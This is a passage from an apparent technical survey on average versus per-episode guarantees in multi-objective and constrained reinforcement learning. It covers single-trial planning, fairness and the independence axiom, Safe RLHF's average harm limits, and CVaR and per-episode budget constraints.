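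A gap can also arise without discounting. The 2022 paper had suggested that the difference fades when episodes last for ever, but Santos and colleagues prove that for long-run averages this depends on the process. If every policy eventually settles into a single set of states, all runs of a given policy have the same long-run averages, so one trial gives the same result as the average over many. If runs can get trapped in different places, the gap can remain, as with the agent that tosses a coin and then stays in the east or the west for ever. When Santos and colleagues added a little noise to the transitions of their test processes, so that no run could stay trapped, the gap disappeared for long-run averages but not for discounted ones.

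### Planning for one episode

Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for one trial with the best policy for infinitely many in three small problems, with 1,000 runs each:

- **Exploration:** the agent should divide six steps as evenly as possible among three states. The single-trial policy did so perfectly every time. The infinite-trials policy randomised in all three states and sometimes divided its time unevenly.
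- **Risk:** over five steps, the agent chose between a safe investment and a riskier one with a higher reward. The aim was a high mean for the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-trial policy did better because it could react to gains and losses as they occurred.
- **Imitation:** over 12 steps, the agent should match an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-trial policy matched the expert exactly, while the infinite-trials policy sometimes missed.

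In the exploration and risk problems, the best single-trial policy was deterministic and depended on the history. The imitation problem shows why memory helps. An agent that picked its state independently at each step, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, would match the target split of 4:8 on average but achieve it exactly in only 24% of episodes, whereas an agent that counts its visits can correct its course during the episode. The researchers chose these problems for their simplicity, so the results show that the loss can occur, but not how common or large it is in other problems.

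Their 2023 paper proves that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for a single trial. The proof treats each possible history as a separate state and gives the whole utility as a reward at the end. This turns the problem into an ordinary single-reward one, in which randomising never helps. An agent that sees only the current state may have to randomise because it doesn't know which history led there, and so it sometimes picks the wrong action.

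With several trials, whether an agent needs to randomise depends on what it knows about the other trials. If the trials follow one another, they amount to one long episode, so a deterministic policy that remembers earlier trials is again enough. The same is true of parallel trials that share information. But identical copies of an agent that act in parallel without communicating may need to randomise. In the three-option example with two copies, every deterministic policy makes both copies choose the same option, and the best score is 2.00, when both choose C. If each copy instead tosses its own coin to choose between A and B, the score is 2.09.

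The proof with histories does not give a practical method, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Mutti and colleagues show that finding the best single-trial policy is NP-hard. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) give a simpler proof and a practical planner in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. The agent goes through the list, includes or skips each number, and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its total and the target.

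For example, take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11. The agent can total exactly 11 only by choosing 3 and 8. With a long list, finding such a combination can be very hard. Reaching the target on average is easy, because including each number with probability 11/16 gives an expected total of 11 whether or not any combination adds up to 11. But if the agent draws independently for each number, its total is 11 in only about 15% of episodes.

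The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each action and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent records the discounted time it has spent on each state-action pair and plans from there, so it needs good actions only for the history it encounters. The planner looks ahead a fixed H steps, which adds a loss of at most 8Lγᴴ, or about 0.0002L when γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

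Santos and colleagues tested the planner on nine combinations of tasks and environments, with ten runs each and 4,000 simulations per action. The table gives some of the average single-trial costs, where lower is better.

| Task | Random actions | Best policy for infinitely many trials | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, a car in a valley | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
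| Imitation, small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, a taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lowest worst-case cost, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations and tied for lowest in the ninth, the taxi imitation task. Because it only approximates the best single-trial policy, the loss from planning for averages may be larger than these differences. It also requires a simulator, and the record it keeps becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions.

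### A threshold of 4.4

Vamplew and colleagues give an example where the bad episodes can be counted directly. Every episode begins with a reward of (1, 0) or (3, 0), with equal probability whatever the agent does. The agent then takes one of five actions, A to E. A gives the least on the first objective and the most on the second, and E does the reverse. C gives (2.5, 6). The user wants at least 4.4 on the first objective and, subject to that, as much as possible on the second.

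After (3, 0), every action reaches 4.4. After (1, 0), only E does.

| Policy | Mean return | Episodes below 4.4 | Second objective in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D by a fair coin | (4.4, 7.5) | half | 10 or 5 |
| Always C | (4.5, 6) | half | 6 |
| E after (1, 0), A after (3, 0) | (4.6, 5) | none | 0 or 10 |

The coin is best under SER, and C is the best deterministic choice if the agent ignores the actual first reward. C's mean exceeds the threshold by 0.1, but a single episode can still fall below it, because the return on the first objective is either 3.5 or 5.5. The third policy meets the threshold in every episode, but it averages less on the second objective and returns zero on it in half the episodes. C is the only one of the three that gives the same return on the second objective every time.

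The coin also causes larger shortfalls than its mean requires. Taking D after (1, 0) and A after (3, 0) gives the same mean of (4.4, 7.5), and half the episodes still miss the threshold, but by at most 0.4. When the coin picks A after (1, 0), the episode misses by at least 1.6. These bounds follow from the table. The opening reward averages 2, so the first-objective rewards of A and E sum to 5.2, and those of A and D sum to 4.8. E must give at least 3.4 to reach the threshold after (1, 0), so A gives at most 1.8 and D at least 3.

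Vamplew and colleagues trained learners for the second and third policies 20 times each and tested each run over 200 episodes. The learners that responded to actual rewards met the threshold in every episode. Among those that used expected rewards, two runs averaged below 4.4 over the 200 episodes. This is unsurprising, since always choosing C has about a 7% chance of such a result. It would take about 270 episodes to be 95% sure that C's average meets the threshold. In another run, the opening reward averaged 1.891 during training. This put C's estimated total at 4.391, just below the threshold, so the agent learned to choose D every time.

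The policy that never misses has to observe the first reward, even after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that this may be impossible outside the laboratory. For example, a robot may train with motion-capture cameras that measure its rewards and then work without them.

In one example, the agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and then chooses between the same two rewards. Its utility is the smaller of the two components of its total reward. An agent that sees the first reward picks the other one and gets a utility of 4 every time. An agent that doesn't see it gets a utility of 0 in half the episodes, however it chooses, and averages 2.

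A learned model that predicts rewards doesn't solve this problem, because it can predict only the average first reward, (2, 2). Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the predicted rewards if it will have to rely on them later. They add a second route that always returns (3, 3). An agent trained this way should take that route and get a utility of 3 in every episode, while an agent that can see its rewards should still take the first route.

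## When is a guarantee that holds only on average acceptable?

A guarantee on the average lets some episodes fall short if others do better. That is reasonable if the same people experience both, and for them the better episodes make up for the worse ones.

### Stores and pools

Vamplew and colleagues describe a factory that makes several products and stores them in a warehouse. Each objective is the daily output of one product. Because customers buy from stock, the factory can work on one product at a time, and only the mean daily output of each product matters.

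A factory that holds stock can rely on a guarantee about average output only if its warehouse can absorb the deviations from that average. Suppose that each day the factory can make 3 units of the first product, 3 of the second or 1 of each, and that customers buy 1.5 units of each. If it alternates between the two products, starts with the first and has 1.5 units of the second in stock, it can serve every customer indefinitely, and its evening stock of either product never exceeds 1.5 units. If it tosses a fair coin every morning instead, mean output is the same, but the standard deviation of each product's total output keeps growing, as in the 100-step example, so any warehouse of fixed size eventually overflows or runs empty.

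Insurance averages returns across owners, much as a warehouse averages them across days. If 100 owners in Space Traders each fly one mission with an 88% chance of success and share the payments equally, each receives between about 0.82 and 0.94 of a payment, with 95% probability, instead of all or nothing. This works only if the missions fail independently. If one solar storm disables every teleporter, the pool is empty when everyone needs it. Insurance also covers only financial losses, so it can't compensate a crew that dies.

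Vamplew and colleagues consider ESR clearly inappropriate for Space Traders, because it forces the trader to fly II, which is far worse for the user's true utility than DI. Their judgement assumes that the trader can tolerate some failed missions. They still accept that a policy with results as variable as those of their mixture of TI and II may not suit every context. Here the extra variation is all in travel time, which has a standard deviation of 7.1 under the mixture and 4.5 under DI. Missions fail about equally often under both.

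### Many episodes are not enough

Hayes and colleagues contrast a flexible employer, who accepts that a commuter is sometimes late, with a strict one, who fines every late arrival. Suppose the commuter leaves home 60 minutes before work starts, and the trip takes 40 minutes on half the days and 70 on the others, for an average of 55. With the flexible employer, the early days make up for the late ones. The strict employer fines the commuter on half of all days, and arriving 20 minutes early on the other days does not cancel any of the fines.

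Hayes and colleagues conclude that a commuter with a strict employer should maximise ESR. Another solution is to count late days as a separate objective. Fines add up over the year, so the expected number of late days determines the expected bill. The average number of late days can therefore be the right measure here, even though the average travel time is not.

A guarantee that holds only on average can be unacceptable even when there are many episodes. A hospital treats thousands of patients, but a patient who receives one treatment has no other episodes to average with. Suppose the objectives are effectiveness and freedom from side effects, the treatments return (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), as in the three-option example, and each patient's utility is √v₁ + √v₂. Giving the first treatment to half the patients and the second to the other half is best under SER, but no patient receives the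 average return. All of them would prefer the third treatment, both before and after learning which of the other two they will get. The hospital can still use averages for quantities that it bears itself, such as spending on drugs.

With a dam, the same operator and the same town bear the results of every episode, but Hayes and colleagues still rule out any random policy that might open the gates and drain the reservoir, however good its other outcomes are. If a policy does this on one day in 10,000, the chance of at least one such day in 30 years is about two thirds. Good days do not undo a flood, and more episodes make one more likely.

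Hayes and colleagues recommend a deterministic policy for the dam, but determinism removes only the risk that comes from the policy's own random draws. A deterministic policy that keeps the lake too full may flood the town just as often as a random one when storms arrive, while choosing randomly between two safe release rates does not endanger anyone.

An irreversible loss can also end the series of episodes over which the operator meant to average. If a trader owns one ship and loses it in the first failed mission, a policy with an 88% success rate yields an average of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, successful missions before the business closes.

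The fishing company described by Vamplew and colleagues is a mixed case. It makes many trips and its cash flow depends on the average catch, but large catches cause storage problems and small ones leave customers dissatisfied. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that such a company should maximise SER subject to a limit on the variation between episodes. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, an agent might alternate between the treasures worth 3 and 50 instead of those worth 1 and 124. This reduces the difference between episodes from 123 to 47, but also the average treasure from 62.5 to 26.5.

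| Case | Many episodes? | Who bears them? | Can a good episode make up for a bad one? | Is the average enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with a warehouse | Yes | The factory | Yes, through stock | Yes |
| Commuter, flexible employer | Yes | The commuter | Yes | Yes |
| Commuter, strict employer | Yes | The commuter | No | Not for travel time |
| Fishing company | Yes | The company and its customers | For cash, but not for fresh fish | For cash only |
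| Patients in a hospital | Yes | A different patient each time | No | No |
| Dam above a town | Yes | The same town | No | No |

All six cases have many episodes, so repetition can't explain the differences between them. A guarantee that holds on average is enough exactly when a good episode can make up for a bad one. A good episode usually can't do that if the episodes affect different people or the loss is permanent.

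### The coin toss and the independence axiom

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, someone who is indifferent between X and Y must also be indifferent between a coin toss that gives X or Z and one that gives Y or Z. Let X be option A, with return (3, 0), and let both Y and Z be option B, with return (0, 3). A toss between B and B is just B, so someone who is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between B and a toss between A and B. An agent that maximises SER with utility √v₁ + √v₂ violates the axiom, because A and B score the same but the toss scores higher.

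Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, explain why choosing between A and B by coin toss can cause trouble. Before the toss, the agent plans to take A on heads and B on tails. After the toss, it seems to face the original choice again, so it would rather toss again. An agent that always acted on this preference would never stop tossing.

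The problem looks worse if the agent prefers one option to the other. With utility 2√v₁ + √v₂, for example, A alone is better than B alone, but the best mixture still draws B a fifth of the time. An agent that draws B will want to draw again. If it redraws every time it gets B, it always ends up with A and loses the benefit of mixing.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the best-known reply. As Dekel and colleagues summarise it, the agent's preferences after the toss should take into account the risk that it has already borne. In the example with equal weights, the coin has landed on tails, but the agent still counts the half of the probability that would have led to A:

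- If it takes B as planned, its average return is (1.5, 1.5), with utility 2.45.
- If it tosses again, A has a total probability of 3/4, and the average return is (2.25, 0.75), with utility 2.37.
- If it switches to A, its average return is (3, 0), with utility 1.73.

The agent therefore keeps to its plan. The same reasoning applies to constraints. Bryce and colleagues' planning problem requires a 60% chance of success overall. The best deterministic plan has only a 50% chance in the rare branch, which is allowed because the common branch has a 75% chance. An agent that applied the 60% requirement separately in each branch would incur a cost of 50 instead of 10 in the rare one, raising the total expected cost from 27 to 35. To follow the lower-cost plan, the agent in the rare branch has to take into account the common branch, even though it will never enter it.

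A drawback of Machina's reply is that the agent's choice still depends on events that did not happen. Dekel and colleagues show that this can conflict with backward induction, the usual method for solving games, which starts from the last move and judges each position by what can still happen. They report that economists' views on what consistency over time requires range from Machina's, that it puts no restriction on preferences, to Hammond's, that only expected utility satisfies it.

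The factory doesn't need Machina's reply, because its outcome is the total stock, not one day's output. Suppose it works for two days and makes the first product on day one. It then has (3, 0) in the warehouse and prefers making the second product to tossing again, because this brings its daily average to (1.5, 1.5). It maximises the expected utility of the total stock, which satisfies the independence axiom. Its second choice depends on the first because the stock from day one still exists. Someone who plays a single episode has no such stock, and can defend the toss only by giving weight to an outcome that might have occurred. Between these extremes, SER is an approximation that improves as the number of episodes grows.

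### Fair chances and fair results

The same dispute arises in welfare economics, where the entries of the return vector are benefits to different people. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if individuals and society both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and society prefers an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, then social welfare is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates Peter Diamond's 1967 criticism of this theorem with two people who need the same kidney. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without, so the sum is 1 whoever gets it. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which also sums to 1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the toss is therefore no better than giving the kidney to the first person. Diamond found this unacceptable because the toss gives both people a fair chance.

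With the utility √v₁ + √v₂, SER gives the coin a score of 1.41 and a direct gift a score of 1, which agrees with Diamond. ESR gives both a score of 1, which agrees with Harsanyi. The disagreement does not depend on the square root. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements that people's chances be fair are inconsistent with the independence axiom. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) therefore changes Harsanyi's axioms to allow a concern for fair chances.

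Defenders of Harsanyi can ask why society should not toss the coin again, since the two people seem to be in the same position as before the first toss. Machina's reply seems more natural here than for a single agent, because the loser has already had a fair chance and a second toss would take something away from the winner.

A third option shows that fair chances differ from fair results. Suppose a coin flip decides whether both people get a kidney or neither does, and we measure fairness by the worse-off person's utility.

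| Method | Expected utilities | Lower expected utility (SER) | Expected utility of the worse-off person (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to the first person | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide who gets it | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide whether both get one or neither does | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SER measures fairness in people's chances, while ESR measures fairness in their results. Under SER, the two coin tosses are equally fair, although the first always leaves one person with nothing while the other gets everything. According to *Fairness and risk attitudes*, theories that try to accommodate Diamond's point usually rely on an aversion to inequality in people's expected good, so they too are about chances. The Gini welfare that Siddique and colleagues maximise is a function of expected returns, so a policy that scores well on it may still favour one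 user throughout each episode. Fair chances tend to become fair results if the same users return for many episodes, but not if each episode has new users.

Diamond's argument is strongest when the good is indivisible, because no compromise is available. Suppose instead that two people can receive benefits of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). A coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected benefit of 1.5, so if they care only about expected benefit, both prefer the toss to the compromise of (1, 1). If each person's utility is the square root of their benefit, the toss gives each an expected utility of 0.87 and the compromise gives each 1. Both then prefer the compromise, and the equal chances offered by the toss aren't enough to justify choosing it.

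### Average limits on harm in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets it out, the model maximises the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model, subject to

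E[cost] ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and the expectation covers both prompts and answers. One prompt and its answer make up an episode.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the weakness of this limit "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. An answer counts as safe if its cost is at most 0, and very safe answers have negative costs. If a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, its average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. As with the hospital's average, the user who gets the very safe answer is usually not the person whom the other answer harms.

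Peng and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with 0 before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the model no longer meets the limit. They trained two models this way and compared them with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that limits average harm.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
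|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B met the average limit by a wide margin, yet the cost model that defined the limit classified 23% of its answers as harmful. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did under every method, perhaps partly because it judged answers to a different set of prompts. Even with RePO, it rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe.

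RePO also had the lowest average cost, so the table alone doesn't show that compensation caused the harmful answers. Peng and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a separate experiment. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it further with the average limit did not make it safer, but training it with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

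Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. They trained seven versions, which weight different parts of the distribution. Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time; five of the versions did better and two did worse. The safest version, which concentrates on the worst answers, reached 97%, even though its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model.

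Tightening an average limit may not prevent large misses in individual cases. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) trained a model to rank text passages by relevance. With an average limit, the model met the requirement comfortably on easy queries but missed it badly on hard ones, and the large misses remained when they tightened the limit. When they applied a limit to each example instead, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell from 120 to 2.4. In a safety task, it fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

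In the safety task, limiting each example also reduced helpfulness less than limiting the average. Models trained with either kind of limit refused all the harmful test prompts, but the win rate on a helpfulness benchmark fell by 5% with per-example limits and by 9% with average limits. In theory, the optimum under a per-example limit can't be better than the optimum under the same limit on the average, so this advantage probably reflects how well each method trains. In a third task, choosing when to call a tool, the per-example limit roughly halved the worst losses but did not improve the main objective.

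Others keep the average for practical reasons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing a limit on every answer would mean optimising against the worst of all possible answers, which makes training brittle. Peng and colleagues agree that it may be impossible to find a model that is safe on every answer, and RePO only pushes the model in that direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the model meets the limit with high probability. The limit still applies to expected harm, so even a model that is certain to meet it can give a harmful answer, as in the example with costs of −10 and 5.

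Choosing a better quantity to average removes part of the problem. For models that read images and text, *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets one limit on the average probability of giving real help with harmful requests and another on the average probability of refusing harmless ones. A probability can't be negative, so a very safe answer can't cancel out the harm from another answer. Because the limits are separate, answers to harmless requests don't lower the average for harmful ones. But a limit of 5%, for example, still allows the model to fully help with 5 in every 100 harmful requests.

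Whether a guarantee that holds only on average is acceptable depends on the harm. A user can usually rephrase a question after a needless refusal, but nobody can withdraw dangerous instructions once someone has used them. An average limit is enough for computing time and other resources that the developer supplies, because using less on one answer offsets using more on another.

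## How can single episodes be protected, and at what cost?

In Space Traders, the mean time of a mission depends on where the user applies the success requirement.

| Requirement | Fastest choice | Mean time | Missions lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of all missions succeed | TI for 80% of missions, II for 20% | 11.2 | 12 |
| Every deterministic policy in use succeeds at least 88% of the time | DI | 14.5 | 10 |
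| Every mission succeeds | II | 22 | 0 |

In the earlier table of policies, TI takes 8.5 on average and II takes 22, so using TI for 80% of missions and II for the rest takes 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for DI. ID and II, the other two policies that reach 88%, are both slower than DI, so mixing them in doesn't help.

The middle row refers to deterministic policies because a random choice between TI and II, counted as one policy, also succeeds 88% of the time. The increase in mean time from 11.2 to 14.5 therefore comes from not mixing in a policy that misses the requirement. Part of the increase goes towards a higher success rate. Replacing TI missions with II missions adds 90 units of time per additional success, so raising the success rate from 88% to 90% this way would bring the mean time to 13. DI also succeeds 90% of the time, losing one ship in ten, but its mean time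 is 1.5 units longer than the mixture's.

### Learning the best deterministic policy

A user who rules out randomising maximises u(E[G]) over deterministic policies only, so the agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances. However, the mean time is longer and the best such policy is harder to find. Standard learners often fail to find it even in Space Traders.

Ding and colleagues trained a standard value-based learner 20 times, for 20,000 missions each time. It ended with DI once, ID 13 times and II four times. In the other two runs it ended with IT, which does not meet the requirement. Vamplew and colleagues had also found DI in only one of 20 runs.

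The main cause is the state-by-state choice described earlier, which leads to ID. Noise also makes the outcome erratic. The learner moved each estimate 1% of the way towards the latest result, which gives the estimate for a route that succeeds 90% of the time a standard deviation of about 0.021. The route is only 0.02 above the threshold, so a short run of failures can make a good route look unacceptable. When Ding and colleagues let the learning rate shrink to zero, the noise faded, and all 20 runs ended with ID.

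They then tried three remedies, each with a shrinking learning rate:

- **A penalty of −1 for failing.** The equivalent threshold is now 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. After the direct route out, the agent carries an expected penalty of −0.1, so the direct route back brings its total to only 0.7, and it chooses the indirect route. All 20 runs found DI. But when the researchers added an extra stop on the direct route, which delays the penalty, no run did.
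- **Statistics from all missions.** The agent estimates how a choice in one state affects the average over all missions, including those that never reach that state. All 20 runs found DI. When the researchers swapped the travel times of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy, all 20 runs still chose DI.
- **Choosing a whole policy before departure.** The agent learns one value for each of the nine policies. This found the best policy in all but one run across every version of the problem.

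Only the last remedy was reliable, and it doesn't scale. With three actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Ding and colleagues recommend looking at policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy as a whole. They cite Röpke and colleagues (2024), who found that such methods usually converge to deterministic policies in practice.

### Mixing only acceptable policies

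An operator can keep the benefits of mixing and still exclude the worst policies by setting a minimum for each policy's expected return, then choosing the probabilities that maximise u(Σ pᵢxᵢ) using only policies that meet it. If nothing in the environment is random, as in Deep Sea Treasure, every episode then meets the minimum.

Suppose the submarine must bring back 50 in treasure on average, in as few steps as possible. The table shows how the average number of steps rises with the minimum treasure required from every single trip.

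| Minimum treasure on each trip | Treasures in the mix | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 124 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 3 and 124 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 5 and 124 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 16 and 124 | 12.1 |
| 50 | 50 only | 14.0 |

Raising the minimum from 1 to 5 adds more than three steps, but raising it further to 16 adds less than one. Even with a minimum of 16, mixing policies is faster than using the best single policy.

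Vamplew and colleagues' suggestion for the fishing company was to limit the variation between episodes instead:

maximise u(E[G]) subject to Var(Gᵢ) ≤ vᵢ for each objective i.

In one example, alternating between the returns (−5, 3) and (−14, 50) gives the treasure a standard deviation of 23.5, compared with 61.5 for alternating between the nearest and furthest treasures.

A variance limit restricts returns above the average as much as returns below it. Alternating between the treasures worth 50 and 124 gives a standard deviation of 37, so limiting the standard deviation to 30 would rule out this mix but allow the mix of 3 and 50. Yet the worst trip in the first mix brings back as much as the best trip in the second. A variance limit suits the company's storage problem, because large catches cause it, but a minimum catch is better for customers who go without fish after a small one.

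### Limiting the probability of a bad episode

When outcomes are random, a user can limit how often an episode falls below an acceptable level b:

P(G₁ < b) ≤ δ.

Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems meet their specifications, distinguish this kind of target from one for the expected value. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) call the first a "satisfaction" objective and the second an "expectation" objective. Their example is a file server that gives each user a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The mean of 416 kB per second is a sensible measure for the administrator, but no user gets that speed. A user who needs at least 1,500 kB per second cares only about the 20% chance of getting the faster connection.

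The two objectives also require different policies. In the earlier example with two places, east and west, one coin toss at the start gives an expected long-run average of (1/2, 1/2), but a policy needs unlimited memory to reach that average on every run.

Brázdil and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For satisfaction objectives, reaching a target exactly can require infinite memory, but random policies without memory can approximate it. For expectation objectives, finite memory and randomisation are always enough, and both may be necessary even for an approximation. For example, suppose the agent can travel west but never return. If it has no memory and leaves the east with any positive probability per step, it is certain to end up in the west, with an average of (0, 1). If it never leaves, it gets (1, 0). It has to remember the result of a coin toss to get an expected average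 near (1/2, 1/2). No policy can reach that average on a single run in this example.

A user may want both kinds of target at once. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the expected long-run averages while requiring a minimum probability that a run's averages stay above given levels. They can decide whether a given combination is achievable in time polynomial in the size of the process. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) discusses "percentile queries", which set a separate probability of meeting each limit. For example, a traveller might want to arrive within an hour on 95% of days and spend less than £10 on 80% of them.

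A probability limit can be turned into a limit on an expected cost, which ordinary constrained learners can handle. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 paper on humanoid and flying robots, does this to keep the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state at or below δ. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number.

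This method can be much stricter than the user intended. If a robot that enters an unsafe area typically spends ten steps there, a limit of δ = 5% allows it to enter in only 0.5% of episodes. Discounting makes the method stricter still because late violations count for less, so an exact guarantee requires a smaller allowance per step. For 100 steps, the paper's formula gives an allowance that is 42% smaller with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 3,400 times smaller with 0.9.

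### Limiting the average of the worst episodes

A limit on the probability of a bad episode doesn't limit how bad it can be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of both. For a cost C, CVaR₀.₁ is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, and the requirement is

CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ d.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR₀.₁ is 100.

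If CVaR₀.₁ is within the budget, at most 10% of episodes can exceed the budget, and large overruns must be even rarer. For costs that are never negative, CVaR₀.₁ is at most ten times the mean. A learner can meet a CVaR limit of 25 by keeping its mean cost below 2.5, although this may be far stricter than necessary.

In Space Traders, where a mission either succeeds or fails, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a minimum success rate. If 12% of missions fail, the worst tenth all fail. For half of the worst tenth to succeed, at most 5% of all missions can fail. The fastest mixture that meets this limit uses TI for a third of missions and takes 17.5 on average, compared with 11.2 for the 88% requirement.

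Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost, using simulated robot navigation among hazards with a budget of 25 per episode. They measured CVaR₀.₁, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, and no algorithm kept it within the budget on any task they report. Most also exceeded the limit on the mean. On the easiest task, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) met that limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, or 5.6 times the budget. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

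Stronger constraints didn't solve the problem in any of the four families of methods tested, including two that respond directly to the worst episodes. Penalising costs more heavily reduced returns to almost zero, but CVaR₀.₁ stayed above about 130.

The results were much better on four tasks in which simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. A method that penalises the predicted worst costs kept CVaR₀.₁ within the budget in every training run on three tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth, while earning high returns. Simpler methods with a lower target for the mean cost also worked in single runs.

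Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. All of the method's test episodes on one running task were safe, with high returns, but only 7% were safe on one navigation task. However, every running task had at least one successful method and no navigation task had any, so some other difference between running and navigation could explain the results. The failures also don't prove that no good policy exists. A robot that earns almost nothing gains little by entering hazards, so its high costs suggest that the learning went wrong.

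### Staying within a budget in every episode

The strictest limits must hold in every episode. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and makes two decisions. Each time, it can pass, which earns and costs nothing, or gamble, which earns 10 and costs either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Requirement | Best policy | Mean reward | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | Gamble twice | 20 | 25% |
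| Cost at most 1 in every episode | Gamble, then gamble again only if the first gamble cost 0 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, but the agent can't see its costs | Gamble once | 10 | 0 |

The agent needs to know how much of the budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this amount to the state. It starts at z₀ = d, the full budget, and after each step

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − costₜ)/γ,

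where γ is the discount factor for costs. The greedy rule for reaching a chosen return updated its remainder in the same way. Whenever z is below zero, the agent receives a penalty instead of its normal reward. An ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the problem without a separate constraint. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1, if any policy can.

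Learners need a finite penalty, and its size matters. In the example, suppose the first gamble used 1 unit of the budget and ending over budget brings a penalty of n. Gambling again changes the expected score by 10 − n/2, so an agent would still gamble again if n were below 20. When Sootla and colleagues raised the penalty from 0 to 100 in one task, fewer episodes exceeded the budget. At 10,000 and above, overruns became more common again, probably for numerical reasons.

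On a pendulum swing-up task, the method kept all 500 test episodes (100 for each of five training runs) within the budget, while methods that limit the average did not. Even if all five policies are equally safe, this result can't rule out an overrun rate of 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, and average performance fell.

One of the four families that Tetteh and Fleming tested also adds the remaining budget to the state, but it failed. The budgets may explain the difference. Sootla and colleagues set theirs at the average cost of an agent trained without a limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's easiest task, agents that earned high returns had average costs of about twice the budget, even when they were trained to limit costs.

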